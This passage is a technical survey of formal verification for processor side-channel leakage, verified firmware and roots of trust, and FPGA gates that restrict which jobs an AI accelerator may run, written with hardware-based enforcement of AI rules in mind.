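Computer scientists call this property non-interference. The processor with the cache violates it, because it takes 7 cycles when k = 0 and 8 when k = 1. Detecting a violation requires comparing runs with different secrets. Many tools therefore build two copies of the processor, give each a different secret and try to prove that the observer's signals never differ.

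Whether a processor leaks s depends on what O includes. On the processor without a cache, an observer who can only measure time learns nothing about s, but one who can probe the memory bus sees whether the first address is 0 or 32, which reveals s.

No useful processor can satisfy the equation for every program. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives the example of a program that waits one second if a secret is true and 100 seconds if it is false, which leaks the secret on any reasonable hardware. A proof therefore has to restrict either the secrets or the programs it covers. Some proofs cover only secrets that the running program has no right to read. Others cover secrets that the program needs, but only if the programmer follows certain rules.

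### Secrets the program may not read

*Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018) describes a method, UPEC, for checking whether a processor leaks secrets that a program is not allowed to read. The verifier takes two copies of the processor's RTL that are identical except for the contents of protected memory, and both run the same program. The tool either finds a program that can observe a difference between the two copies' behavior or proves that no such program exists.

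*MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) starts the two copies in a symbolic state that stands for every possible history of inputs, so checking a few clock ticks can support a conclusion about runs of any length. As in the functional proofs, engineers need helper invariants to exclude states that can never occur but could cause false alarms.

Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *VeriCHERI*, adapted UPEC to CHERI and applied it to CHERIoT-Ibex without using any ISA specification. Their tool picks an arbitrary address x and assumes that no capability available to the current task grants access to x. They then try to prove three properties:

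- The core never writes to x.
- The core never reads from x.
- After the next clock tick, the task still has no capability that grants access to x.

Since x is arbitrary, the proofs cover every protected address. They also take fairly little computation, because each property concerns a single copy of the core over one or two ticks. The fourth property is the two-copy UPEC check, which matters when the second property fails. A core that reads x and discards the value may still be safe if the value affects nothing the task can observe.

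The assumption about x must cover every place in the core that can hold a capability. Failed proofs led the team to 40 of these places, including a pipeline buffer. The team also found two ordinary bugs. Storing a capability takes two memory accesses, and the core checked only the first against the bounds. The setup guide gave the wrong polarity for the input pin that enables CHERI protection, so a customer who followed it could have left the protection off.

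The team found the timing leak when it checked instruction fetches. If a task tried to jump to a protected address, the core fetched the protected data before it raised an exception. It never executed that data, but the delay before the exception depended on part of it. By measuring the delay, a task could learn a little about each protected word. This kind of leak is called Meltdown-style, after a 2018 attack in which an ordinary program read the operating system kernel's memory.

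The functional proof could not have found this leak, because it covers neither timing nor the performance counter that the fetched data also affected. Duque Antón's team changed the core so that illegally fetched instructions never enter it. The two-copy check then succeeded in 18 minutes. The whole study took about two person-months. Earlier security proofs for CHERI-MIPS and Arm's Morello took three to four person-years each and covered only the ISA, not a processor.

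VeriCHERI assumes a single core, a trusted operating system that switches between tasks, and memory that works correctly. The two copies also start with identical processor state, so the proof doesn't cover traces that another program leaves in the processor while computing with its own key. The proof also doesn't show that an addition gives the right sum, and Duque Antón and colleagues intend it to be used alongside functional verification.

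### Secrets the program computes with

A program that signs messages has to read its key, and it can leak the key through its timing even if other programs cannot read its memory. Cryptographers therefore write such programs in a "constant-time" style, in which secrets never determine a branch, a memory address or an operand of an instruction whose duration varies. This works only if the processor's timing depends on nothing besides these three things.

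A hardware-software leakage contract states that assumption precisely. For each instruction, it lists what the processor's timing may reveal. Let C(p, k) be the sequence of values that the contract lists as the program runs, one instruction at a time, on the ISA model. A processor satisfies the contract if, for all p, k and k′,

C(p, k) = C(p, k′) implies O(p, k) = O(p, k′).

The programmer must ensure that C(p, k) does not depend on k. If the processor also satisfies the contract, the observer learns nothing about k. Suppose a contract for the processor with the one-line cache lists the address of every load. The example program then has different contract values for s = 0 and s = 1, so the contract allows the leak and the programmer has to fix the program.

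Wang and colleagues built LeaVe, the first tool to check RTL against such contracts. It runs two copies of a processor and assumes that their contract values match. It starts by guessing that every register and wire has the same value in both copies, then drops the guesses that the solver refutes with counterexamples. It stops when the remaining guesses, if true in one clock cycle, must also be true in the next. If those guesses still include that instructions finish at the same times in both copies, an observer who sees only those times learns no more than the contract allows.

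LeaVe was applied to three open-source RISC-V designs. Every contract allows the processor to leak which instructions the program executes, and the table shows what else each one has to allow.

| Core | What else timing may reveal | Proof time |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, two stages | Nothing | 7 minutes |
| DarkRISCV, three stages | Nothing | 11 minutes |
| Sodor, two stages | Branch outcomes | 1.6 hours |
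| Ibex, two stages | Branch outcomes, whether a divisor is zero, whether a memory address is aligned | 24.7 hours |
| Ibex with the one-line cache | Branch outcomes, whether a divisor is zero, full memory addresses | 23.3 hours |
| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | The same as plain Ibex, plus the numbers multiplied | 21.5 hours |

On Ibex, a division takes 1 cycle if the divisor is zero and 37 cycles otherwise. An unaligned address, one that does not fall on a word boundary, needs two memory accesses. Code that looks up a table at a secret but always aligned address would be safe on plain Ibex but leak on the version with the cache. A contract therefore applies to one configuration of a core, and a regulator would have to know which one the chip uses.

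The proofs assume that no exceptions or interrupts occur and that the program uses no privileged or compressed instructions. The leak in CHERIoT-Ibex involved an exception, so a proof with these assumptions would have missed it. LeaVe also assumes that the processor is functionally correct. When Wang's team instead compared Sodor with a separate ISA model, the proof took 33.5 hours. The functional proof of Ibex by Ploix and colleagues does not automatically justify this assumption, because it covers a configuration with three pipeline stages and leaves out multiplication and division.

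*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) uses Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove correctness and non-leakage together for a four-stage core with branch prediction, exceptions and interrupts. Interrupts make the two properties hard to separate because the ISA leaves the processor some freedom over when to respond to them. A core could be functionally correct and still leak a key bit by responding at once if the bit was 1 and one instruction later if it was 0. *Granite* allows the core to base such choices only on public information.

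The proof also exposed a mistake in the contract. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address that software has written to a special register, so a secret written there could affect the timing. The usual constant-time rules do not mention this register, and Lau and colleagues could not complete the proof until they added it to the contract.

They then proved that a compiled program for the Salsa20 cipher does not reveal its key or message through cycle-by-cycle timing on this core. The final theorem is about the program's binary and the circuit, so a reader does not need to trust the compiler or the contract. The main things a reader still has to trust are Rocq, an abstract model of memory, and about 200 lines of code that translate the circuit into SystemVerilog. The core implements only some RISC-V instructions. Lau's team ran its main circuit through FPGA design tools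 but did not test it as part of a complete system.

### Tracking secrets through a circuit

Analyzing two copies of a processor gives a verification tool a large problem to solve, but information-flow tracking needs only one copy. It gives every signal an extra bit, called a taint bit, which is 1 if the signal may depend on a secret.

If an AND gate has a secret input a and a public input b, its output is 0 whenever b = 0, so it reveals nothing about a. A precise rule therefore taints the output only when b = 1. A simpler rule taints the output whenever either input is tainted. It never misses a leak, but it raises false alarms.

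Even precise rules can taint a signal that reveals nothing about the secret when the signals it is computed from are related. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a secret bit c and a public bit d. One gate computes "c and d", another computes "not c and d", and a third combines the two results with AND. The final output is always 0, because c cannot be both 1 and 0. But when c = 0 and d = 1, both inputs to the last gate are tainted, so the rules taint its output too.

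Engineers often use taint bits in simulation, which gives stronger evidence than a test but weaker evidence than a proof. If the output stays untainted in a simulated run, no other value of the secret could have changed the output with the same public inputs. The run gives no evidence about other public inputs.

Researchers used Radix, a commercial simulation tool, to test the controller of the one-time-programmable memory in the OpenTitan root of trust. This memory holds data for secure boot and attestation, according to IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025). The researchers found a potential leak and proposed a fix, and the OpenTitan team issued a patch. The finding is useful because a leak in this block could undermine everything that relies on the root of trust, but it doesn't prove that the patched controller has no other leaks.

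### Larger cores

Server processors are much harder to verify, partly because they speculate. They predict which way a branch will go and start executing instructions before the prediction has been checked. If it was wrong, they discard the results, but the instructions may already have changed the cache. The Spectre attacks use such changes to read secrets that the program would never have accessed if its instructions had been executed in order.

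As of October 2026, contract proofs exist only for relatively simple processors, according to Reineke. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) may be the largest step towards proofs for processors that use speculation. Reineke credits its method with proofs for the two-stage Sodor core and a simple out-of-order processor. MIT CSAIL's *Giving verification more logic and more scale* reports that baseline methods often failed to finish such proofs within seven days.

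Results for BOOM, the open-source out-of-order core, are narrower. The VeloCT tool can prove that certain instructions are safe to use with secret operands. But its list of safe instructions excludes every branch and memory instruction, even those with public inputs, and few real programs can do without them. For CVA6, the core that can run Linux, researchers have derived a contract from a large set of tests, so it may omit leaks that the tests did not trigger.

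Information-flow tracking on large designs has also become faster. On Mega-BOOM, which has about 136,000 cells (basic circuit elements), precise taint logic made the design 5.81 times as large and the simulation 144 times slower. Fan and colleagues automatically add precision only where it is needed to remove false alarms. Across Ibex, Rocket and four versions of BOOM, this cut the average slowdown from about 35-fold to 1.8-fold. They tested these cores but did not prove them secure. *Compass* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar strategy for formal verification but, according to Fan's team, relied on engineers to decide how to refine the taint logic.

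Buyers of closed commercial processors have even less evidence. Outsiders can test these processors against a contract, and such tests have found previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD chips, but outsiders cannot prove anything about the RTL without access to it. An optional RISC-V extension, Zkt, lets a manufacturer declare that the execution time of certain instructions does not depend on their data. This declaration covers only individual instructions and does not rule out leaks through speculation.

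### A processor that sees only encrypted data

Another approach is to shrink the part that handles secrets until a complete proof is possible. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (Tan, Fisseha and colleagues, 2023) does this for Sequestered Encryption, a design that adds a small hardware enclave to an ordinary processor. The enclave decrypts numbers, performs one operation on them, such as an addition, and encrypts the result. The rest of the processor and all the software have access only to the encrypted numbers, so they need not be trusted.

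Each encryption combines a 64-bit value with 64 fresh random bits to produce a 128-bit ciphertext, so if the enclave adds the same two numbers twice, the two results look unrelated. The enclave has no instructions for branching on a secret or using one as a memory address. A program that needs to choose between two values gives both to the enclave with an encrypted condition, and gets back a new ciphertext that doesn't show which value the enclave selected.

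Tan and colleagues proved by hand that if every secure instruction meets certain requirements, no program can leak the protected data, either directly or through digital side channels such as timing and memory access patterns. They then used Jasper, the commercial verification tool, to check seven versions of the enclave's RTL against those requirements. The three correct versions passed, and the tool detected the leaks in the four flawed ones.

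The proof assumes that the random number generator and the mechanism that puts the user's key into the enclave work correctly, that the cipher is secure, and that the attacker cannot measure or alter anything inside the enclave. Under these assumptions, the result is strong because it covers all programs and needs no trusted operating system.

It would be less useful for enforcing rules on AI, because it protects only confidentiality. An operator could corrupt the computation without exposing the data, by skipping instructions or feeding the enclave the wrong ciphertexts. The encryption would also add substantial overhead for a large model. A 16-bit weight encrypted on its own would take up eight times as much memory, and every arithmetic operation would require decrypting its inputs and encrypting its result.

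### Observers outside the proofs

In all these proofs, the observer sees only digital signals at clock ticks. Real chips also draw power and emit electromagnetic radiation, and both can depend on the data the chip processes. Lau and colleagues exclude power, physical access and timing differences within a clock cycle. Tan's team excludes power and electromagnetic measurements, as well as frequency throttling, where a chip changes its clock speed to limit its power use or temperature. Throttling can turn a difference in power into a difference in running time, which software can measure without physical access to the chip.

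Faults that an attacker induces, for example with a voltage pulse, are also outside the model.

Verifiers can extend the model to some of these effects. Reineke describes a proof that Ibex is protected against power side channels, using a contract that lists what its power consumption may reveal. Such a proof still depends on how well the model describes the finished chip's power consumption. OpenTitan's developers use simulation and verification tools to look for vulnerabilities to power analysis and fault injection before manufacture, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification*. They also run physical tests on FPGAs.

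These proofs protect signing keys better than other secrets, because the code that uses a key is short and can run on a small core, and constant-time programming is well established. An operator who extracted a guarantee processor's attestation key could forge statements about what the accelerator had run. Even a leak of one bit per second would reveal a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes. But the operator physically has the chip and can also measure its power consumption, so a proof that covers only timing would not be enough to protect the key.

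At the same rate, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years to leak. A slow timing leak therefore threatens the weights mainly because it could reveal the key that encrypts them. Once decrypted, the weights have to pass through an accelerator, and none of these proofs covers accelerators. An accelerator that skips multiplications by zero to save time could reveal how many of the weights are zero.

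The two-run property also has to change before it can apply to weights. Two models with different weights usually give different answers, so an observer who sees the answers will see different traces even on hardware with no flaws. The contract would have to list the answers as public, and the proof could then show only that the hardware reveals nothing more about the weights than the answers do.

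## Verified firmware and the record of shipped chips

A guarantee processor applies its rules through firmware, so a regulator needs proof that the processor obeys its ISA, that the firmware does what the rules require, and that these two proofs fit together. Researchers have produced such proofs for a few small devices, including one that signs certificates on a modified version of OpenTitan's Ibex core. There is less evidence for commercial chips. Nvidia has shipped more than a billion RISC-V cores, but the proofs it describes cover selected pieces of firmware, and most only rule out errors such as buffer overruns.

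### One definition of the instruction set

Suppose one team proves that a compiler correctly translates programs into RISC-V instructions, and another proves that a processor correctly executes those instructions. Each proof needs a formal definition of the RISC-V instruction set. If the two definitions differ, both proofs can be valid and the compiled program can still fail on the processor.

Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V*, describe a mistake that could have had this effect. RISC-V has an instruction that reads a control register and then sets chosen bits in it. If the program names register 0 as the source of those bits, the processor must read the control register without writing to it. The first version of their definition wrote to it anyway, so a program that tried to read the core's read-only identification number got an exception instead.

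Kan and Ertel found the mistake by running the official RISC-V tests, then corrected both the definition and the property to be proved. The corrected definition passes all 3,228 test cases for the extensions it supports. Their 131 proofs about individual instructions were not enough to prevent such mistakes, because a person who misreads the manual can put the same misreading into the definition and the property.

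Representing programs as interaction trees lets compiler and hardware proofs share one definition. At each point in the tree, the program finishes with a result, takes a silent internal step, or performs an event, such as reading a register. An event has one branch for every possible reply. For example, the tree for an instruction that adds registers 2 and 3 and puts the sum in register 1 has two register reads followed by a write.

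Trees can be used to compare programs in different languages. Suppose a program loads element 3 of an array of four-byte elements that starts at address 1000. In LLVM IR, a language that compilers use internally, one operation computes the address 1012 and another loads from it. The RISC-V version needs three instructions, which shift 3 left by two bits to get 12, add 1000, and load. If we treat register operations as silent steps, each tree has one visible event, a load from address 1012. Kan and Ertel proved that the two versions match for every starting address and index whose computed address fits in 32 bits.

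On the hardware side, they proved that an arithmetic circuit gives the right results for ten integer operations. They have not yet verified a whole processor or a general compiler. They wrote their definition by hand to follow the Sail model closely, but leave a proof that the two agree to future work.

### From a light bulb to a signing device

An earlier system joined all these layers for a much simpler task, switching a light bulb in response to commands sent over Ethernet. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) proves the application, device drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor correct in a single theorem in Coq, the proof checker now called Rocq. According to a SIGPLAN conference summary, the team first built the controller from a commercial microcontroller and ordinary C code, then replaced the hardware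 and software separately with verified versions. The verified processor has a four-stage pipeline.

In outline, the proofs join as follows. Let T_source(p) be the set of input and output histories that the source program p allows, T_ISA(m) the set that the ISA definition allows for machine code m, and T_proc(m) the set that the processor can produce. The compiler proof and the processor proof establish

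T_ISA(compile(p)) ⊆ T_source(p) for every valid p, and T_proc(m) ⊆ T_ISA(m) for every m.

Setting m = compile(p) gives T_proc(compile(p)) ⊆ T_source(p), which no longer mentions the ISA. Bourgeat, Clester and colleagues, who wrote the shared definition, point out in *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* (2021) that this leaves an auditor much less to read. Suppose the definition had swapped addition and subtraction by mistake. The verified compiler would use the subtraction instruction for every addition, the verified processor would execute that instruction as an addition, and the light bulb would still work. But the processor would fail on everybody else's RISC-V programs.

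The software had to be simple for this to work. The compiler never uses virtual memory, floating-point numbers, atomic instructions or control registers, and all code runs at the highest privilege level. That might be acceptable in a guarantee processor with one fixed task, but not in one that has to isolate several programs from each other.

Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues later verified all the software on a small server that changes one bit of stored state when it receives an authenticated message (*Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, 2024). Their theorem covers the software down to machine code, so readers still have to accept the ISA definition.

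The light-bulb theorem covers functional correctness, so a device could satisfy it and still leak a secret through its timing. Hardware security modules, single-purpose devices that hold keys and use them on request, need a stronger property. Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022), in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, verified three such modules, including their software, circuits and timing. Their framework, Knox, compared the circuit directly with a description of the device's task. This comparison was too hard for the solver when the software used public-key cryptography.

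Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues solved this problem in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* with a framework called Parfait, which splits the comparison into steps between five levels, from the specification through C and assembly to the circuit. Both frameworks define security with an imaginary device that contains only the specification and an emulator. The emulator can send commands to the specification and receive the replies, but it has no access to the key. The real device is secure if some emulator can reproduce the signals on its output wires at every clock tick, whatever an attacker puts on the input wires. If the device took longer to sign when a certain key bit was 1, no emulator could reproduce that delay without the key, and the proof would fail.

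The signing module can fail for several reasons, such as a number outside the permitted range, but the specification requires it to give the caller the same reply for every failure. The running time must not reveal the reason either, so the developers made the code always compute a signature, then blank it out if any check had failed.

The finished module has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of hardware code, most of it the Ibex core. The proof shows that the module leaks nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows. A reader also has to trust about 100 lines that describe how to communicate with the device, several verification tools, two compilers, and an argument on paper that connects the computer-checked parts.

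This result has limited use for OpenTitan itself. The team removed Ibex's asynchronous resets and replaced its multiplier with a simpler one, so the proof does not cover the original multiplier, which the CHERIoT-Ibex proof also left out. The threat model excludes power measurements, electromagnetic radiation and other physical attacks. Parfait also verifies one program on one circuit rather than proving that the core runs every program correctly.

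FlexHEG's designers want to be able to update the rules in a guarantee processor, and under this approach each new version of the firmware would need its own proof. The computer time looks manageable. Checking the signing module on Ibex took 80 hours, while a much simpler password-hashing module took about six minutes. Once the framework existed, a developer wrote and verified the password-hashing software in two hours. Moving the modules to another small RISC-V core, PicoRV32, took another two hours.

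### Kernels and security monitors

A guarantee processor that runs several programs needs a kernel or a monitor to separate them. The seL4 kernel has had a proof down to its RISC-V binary since 2021, when no other 64-bit architecture had an operating system with comparable verification, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021).

The more recent proof of xv6, the teaching operating system that AI agents helped to verify, also starts from the compiled binary. It shows, among other things, that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official Sail model of RISC-V.

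The Sail bug concerns the page table, which records where each page of a program's memory is and what the program may do with it. When a program uses a page, the core marks that page's entry. In the model, the core wrote back its copy of the whole entry without checking whether the entry had changed in the meantime. If the kernel, running on one core, cleared an entry to take a page away from a program, another core could restore the old entry while marking it. The program would then regain access to a page that might have been reassigned. The model's developers agreed that this was a real problem.

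A processor with the same bug would have matched the specification. CHERIoT-Ibex has no virtual memory, so the bug does not affect its proof, but it would matter for a larger core that runs Linux.

The xv6 proof also shows that two valid proofs cannot always be combined. It assumes that all cores see writes to memory in a single order that respects the order in which each core made them. RISC-V's rules are looser and can let two writes to different addresses appear in the opposite order. Lee and Kang proved that their out-of-order multiprocessor follows the looser rules, which does not guarantee that the verified xv6 would work on it. Somebody would have to prove a stronger property of the processor or adapt the kernel proof. The xv6 theorem also does not rule out one program learning another's secrets.

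IBM's *ACE* (Ozga, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), designed for embedded RISC-V systems, tries to protect programs even from the operating system. A small security monitor separates confidential virtual machines from one another and from the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. To keep the monitor simple, ACE fixes the amount of confidential memory at start-up and lets the hypervisor create a confidential machine with a single call, so an attacker cannot interfere with one that is half built.

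The monitor has about 8,000 lines of code in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory. About 240 of those lines are "unsafe" code, which the compiler cannot check fully, and much of the proof effort goes into them. The monitor creates a token for each page of confidential memory. It gives a page to a virtual machine by moving the page's token into that machine's records, and Rust's rules prevent it from giving away the same token twice. Ozga and colleagues proved that a core part of the monitor, including code that reads a page through its token, is memory-safe.

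The proofs for the rest of the monitor and for its security properties were still in progress. Those proofs matter because memory safety does not guarantee isolation. A memory-safe monitor could still assign a page to a new virtual machine without erasing the previous owner's data.

ACE also assumes that the hardware is correct and that switching between virtual machines clears all traces from the microarchitecture. It excludes physical attacks, so it is a poor match for cases where the operator owns the machine. The prototype's evaluation board had no root of trust for attestation, so the team used a fixed key in the software. The board also lacked the standard unit that limits which memory other devices can access directly. The monitor shares the highest privilege level with OpenSBI, a separate firmware library, so a serious bug in that library could undermine a proof about the monitor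 alone.

The slowdown depends on the workload. Confidential machines ran a processor benchmark about as fast as ordinary ones, but a web server on them handled roughly half as many requests. Some took up to 30 seconds to start instead of 10.

### What Nvidia proves about its firmware

Nvidia's GPUs contain small control processors that handle tasks such as secure boot and attestation. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider these processors a promising place to enforce rules on AI because they are on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator and can access its state directly. Petrie and Aarne write that each GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 RISC-V cores and that the security logic on them "appears to be formally verified".

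The published evidence supports a narrower claim, that Nvidia uses the programming language SPARK to prove the absence of run-time errors in selected modules of this firmware. Such errors include numerical overflows and access to memory outside the permitted range. Most of the evidence comes from AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK and so has an interest in presenting the results well. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) summarises a talk by two Nvidia employees. It reports that Nvidia began moving its control processors to RISC-V in 2016, put 10 to 40 cores in each chipset, and had shipped more than a billion cores by 2024.

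A SPARK programmer attaches contracts to code. For a function that copies a message into a 64-byte buffer, the contract could require the message to be at most 64 bytes long. The SPARK tool then tries to prove that every call meets this condition for all inputs. If it succeeds, no message can overrun the buffer.

This is valuable because attackers often exploit such errors. An Nvidia manager estimated that about 70% of common published vulnerabilities cannot occur in SPARK, according to AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*. But a function that accepted every signature as valid would also have no run-time errors. To rule out such a function, somebody has to specify when a signature is valid and prove that the function follows the specification.

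Nvidia verifies functional properties only "in some cases", according to the case study's main text, although the summary mentions proofs that root-of-trust applications conform to their specifications. One engineer needed such proofs for critical parts of an embedded operating system. Nvidia also uses SPARK for the code in the boot ROM and the checks on the GPU's firmware image. Nvidia's *Maximum Security Vision* describes SPARK as able to prove whether code is "error-free", but a proof can rule out only the kinds of error it covers.

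Nvidia can also combine SPARK with code in C or assembly. The tool then proves that a call to the other code meets that code's preconditions, but engineers have to test whether the code returns what it should. All these proofs concern firmware and provide no evidence that the cores, which include Nvidia's own RISC-V extensions, execute instructions correctly. An outside regulator would need access to the code to rerun the proofs.

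In late 2018, a small team converted nearly all the code of two security applications from C to SPARK in three months. One manager had expected development to take twice as long as in C, but when his team chose small, isolated components, he found the delay only "a minor annoyance". The engineer working on the operating system called his first attempts to prove complicated algorithms "disastrous", but once he had learned the method, he found no loss of speed compared with equivalent C code.

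### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Outsiders can inspect much more of OpenTitan because its developers publish the RTL, firmware, documentation and tests for a complete root-of-trust chip. Some parts that depend on the factory, such as analogue circuits, remain proprietary. In February 2025, Google announced that Nuvoton had begun fabricating production OpenTitan chips.

The proofs about OpenTitan cover separate pieces in different configurations. Ploix and colleagues verified most of Ibex's instructions, while Parfait verified complete programs on an altered Ibex. Proofs about Ibex alone don't cover the production chip's coprocessor, which handles the large-number arithmetic in signature checks.

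The two known flaws relevant to this chip are a missing pipeline flush in Ibex and a possible leak in the controller for one-time-programmable memory. People found both by looking for them with specialised methods.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra, an open root of trust that a manufacturer builds into a larger chip, such as a server processor or an accelerator. Building it in makes it harder to remove or bypass than a separate chip on the circuit board. Its RTL, ROM code and firmware are public, and its developers have published formal properties for several cryptographic blocks, including the one that computes SHA-256 hashes. Caliptra uses a RISC-V core called VeeR EL2, so the Ibex proofs do not apply to it.

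A company that adds Caliptra to an accelerator decides how to connect it, and the rest of the accelerator usually stays closed. A correct root of trust could attest to the firmware it measured even if another component changed that firmware after measurement.

### GhostWrite and the limits of a clean record

The GhostWrite flaw in T-Head's C910 exposed physical memory because some vector instructions bypassed address translation. Researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, found it in 2024 by running the same instructions on different RISC-V processors and comparing the results.

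A verified kernel would not have helped. The xv6 theorem that user programs cannot corrupt the kernel assumes that every access by a user program goes through the page table, and on the C910 some accesses did not.

A functional proof of the core could have exposed the flaw, but only if it included the vector instructions. The C910 implements an early draft of the vector extension that differs from the final standard, so the verifiers would have had to specify that draft first. Comparing chips took much less work, and it works when at least one of the other chips behaves correctly and the tests happen to include the faulty instruction.

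T-Head announced the C910 in 2019, five years before the flaw became public. Years of use are weak evidence that a processor has no such flaws, because most users run ordinary programs, while an attacker looks for rare instruction sequences that nobody has tried. Selling a billion cores of one design adds little evidence that the design is correct, because they all share its errors.

Large-scale use is better evidence on practical matters. It shows that a manufacturer can produce a design in volume and that engineers can maintain its firmware. Nvidia's experience also gives some idea of how much effort partial verification takes. Published flaws are harder to interpret, because their number depends on how many people have looked and what they could inspect. An open root of trust with several repaired flaws may well be safer than a closed one with no published flaws.

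## FPGA prototypes that decide which jobs an AI accelerator may run

A designer can avoid much of the work of verifying a guarantee processor and its firmware by building the check into FPGA logic. One such circuit, WADJET, which El-Hadedy described in November 2026, sits between a processor and a matrix-multiplication accelerator and releases only jobs that a separate authority has approved. The circuit is small enough for a tool to prove 33 properties of it in about 15 seconds. But it runs on a modest development board and does not check the data the accelerator processes. The design closest to data-centre hardware, ccAI, does not check whole jobs.

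### Three conditions for a gate

Since the operator's software is allowed to use the accelerator, the gate has to decide whether the authority approved this particular job, and whether the approval is still unused. El-Hadedy sets three conditions:

- The gate is the processor's only path to the accelerator's registers.
- No part of a job reaches the accelerator until the gate has checked all of it.
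- The gate marks an approval as used before it starts to release the job.

An operator could bypass a gate that failed any one of these requirements. If there were a second path to the accelerator, the operator's software would use it. If the gate passed on parts of a job as they arrived, the accelerator could receive a combination of settings that nobody had approved. And if the gate did not record used approvals, an operator with permission for one training step could repeat it a million times, which would defeat any limit on computation.

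WADJET meets the first condition through its wiring. A processor controls other hardware by reading and writing numbered addresses. El-Hadedy's chip combines an Arm processor with FPGA logic, and the only part of that logic the processor can address is the gate's own registers. The accelerator's registers have addresses only on a separate bus that starts at the gate, so hostile software can't reach them whatever address it writes to. This protection holds only while the FPGA's configuration stays the same, so whoever controls the bitstream, the reset and the loading of keys can defeat the gate.

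The accelerator still reads and writes its matrices directly in memory, so bulk data never passes through the gate. This keeps the gate small and fast, but it also means that the gate controls the address from which the accelerator reads its weights without checking the weights themselves. An operator could put a different model's weights at the approved address, and the gate would release the job.

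### From a sealed job to twelve register writes

A job consists of 12 register writes. Each takes eight bytes, four for the register's address and four for the value, so the job is 96 bytes. The authority runs on a separate board and shares a 128-bit key with the gate. It gives each job a sequence number and encrypts the job with Ascon-AEAD128, a cipher that NIST standardized for small devices. The cipher also produces a tag, a 128-bit check value that only a holder of the key can compute. Changing any part of the job or its sequence number makes the tag invalid.

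The operator's software does not have the key. It copies the sealed job into the gate's input buffer and asks the gate to process it. The gate then works through these steps:

1. It checks that its key is locked and that the request has the right form.
2. It decrypts the job into a second buffer, the quarantine.
3. It checks the tag and discards the job if the tag is wrong.
4. It compares the sequence number s with last_seq, the highest number it has accepted since its last reset, and discards the job unless s > last_seq.
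5. It sets last_seq to s.
6. It confirms that the job has the declared length and writes the 12 values to the accelerator one at a time, with the start bit last.

The quarantine is necessary because this type of cipher produces decrypted data before it finishes checking the tag. If that data went straight to the accelerator, a forged job could change the accelerator's settings before the check failed. In WADJET, no wire leads from the cipher to the accelerator, and the part of the circuit that writes the registers reads only from quarantine.

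The order of steps 5 and 6 also matters. The gate updates last_seq before it writes to the accelerator, so if a bus error interrupts the release, the job is lost. The accelerator may hold some of its settings, but it does not run because the start bit never arrived. If the gate updated last_seq only after the last write, the approval would still count as unused after such an error, and the software could submit the job again.

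The sequence numbers do not have to be consecutive. If last_seq is 40 and the software holds approvals 41, 42 and 43, it may submit 43 first, but then 41 and 42 can never run. An operator can therefore waste approvals, which a regulator has little reason to mind, but cannot reuse them. A reset sets last_seq back to zero, which would make old approvals valid again if the key stayed the same, so trusted software has to load a new key at every restart. El-Hadedy tested this by presenting a job from before a restart, and the gate rejected its tag.

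The key is another weak point because the authority and the gate share it. An operator who extracted it from the chip could approve its own jobs. El-Hadedy's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels.

### Mixing two approved jobs

A simpler gate could check a tag on each register write and forward the write immediately, but software could defeat it by combining writes from two approved jobs. In the table below, job A multiplies two 8 × 8 matrices and job B multiplies two 64 × 64 matrices. The software sends A's first four writes, which set the input and weight addresses, and then B's last eight.

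| Setting | Approved job A | Approved job B | What the accelerator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input address | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 (from A) |
| Weight address | 30,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 (from A) |
| Output address | 50,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 (from B) |
| Matrix size | 8 × 8 | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 (from B) |

The authority approved each of these writes, so every tag is valid. But the accelerator now reads 4,096 values from address 10,000, where the authority had approved only 64, and puts the result in B's output buffer. A counter that only has to increase does not prevent this. If the authority approved A before B, all of A's writes have lower numbers than B's, so the mixture arrives in increasing order and passes the check.

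El-Hadedy tried this in a software model with 1,000 pairs of random jobs, switching from job A to job B at each of the 11 possible points. In 8,000 of the 11,000 attempts, the model accelerator started a job that nobody had approved. In the other 3,000, the switch came after all of job A's addresses and sizes had been written. The remaining writes are the same in every job, so the result was job A. When the model checked whole jobs instead, it released no writes in any attempt.

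The figure of 8,000 follows from the job format, in which 8 of the 11 switching points produce a mixture, and does not measure how often real attacks would succeed. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the argument from two jobs, and the repetitions add little. A stricter version of the simple gate requires the numbers on the writes to be consecutive. It rejects B's first write after A's fourth, so the mixture never starts. Checking whole jobs has a smaller advantage over this stricter gate, which is that it keeps partial jobs out of the registers. That would matter for an accelerator that acts on some settings immediately or keeps old settings for the next job.

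An attacker might also be able to mix jobs through timing. WADJET accepts a new job as soon as the accelerator acknowledges the last write of the previous one, without waiting for the computation to finish. In El-Hadedy's tests the software waited, but hostile software with two unused approvals would not have to wait. If an accelerator reads its settings again while running, the second job's values could change the first job partway through. El-Hadedy leaves to future work a gate that waits until the accelerator is idle.

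### Tests with a language model

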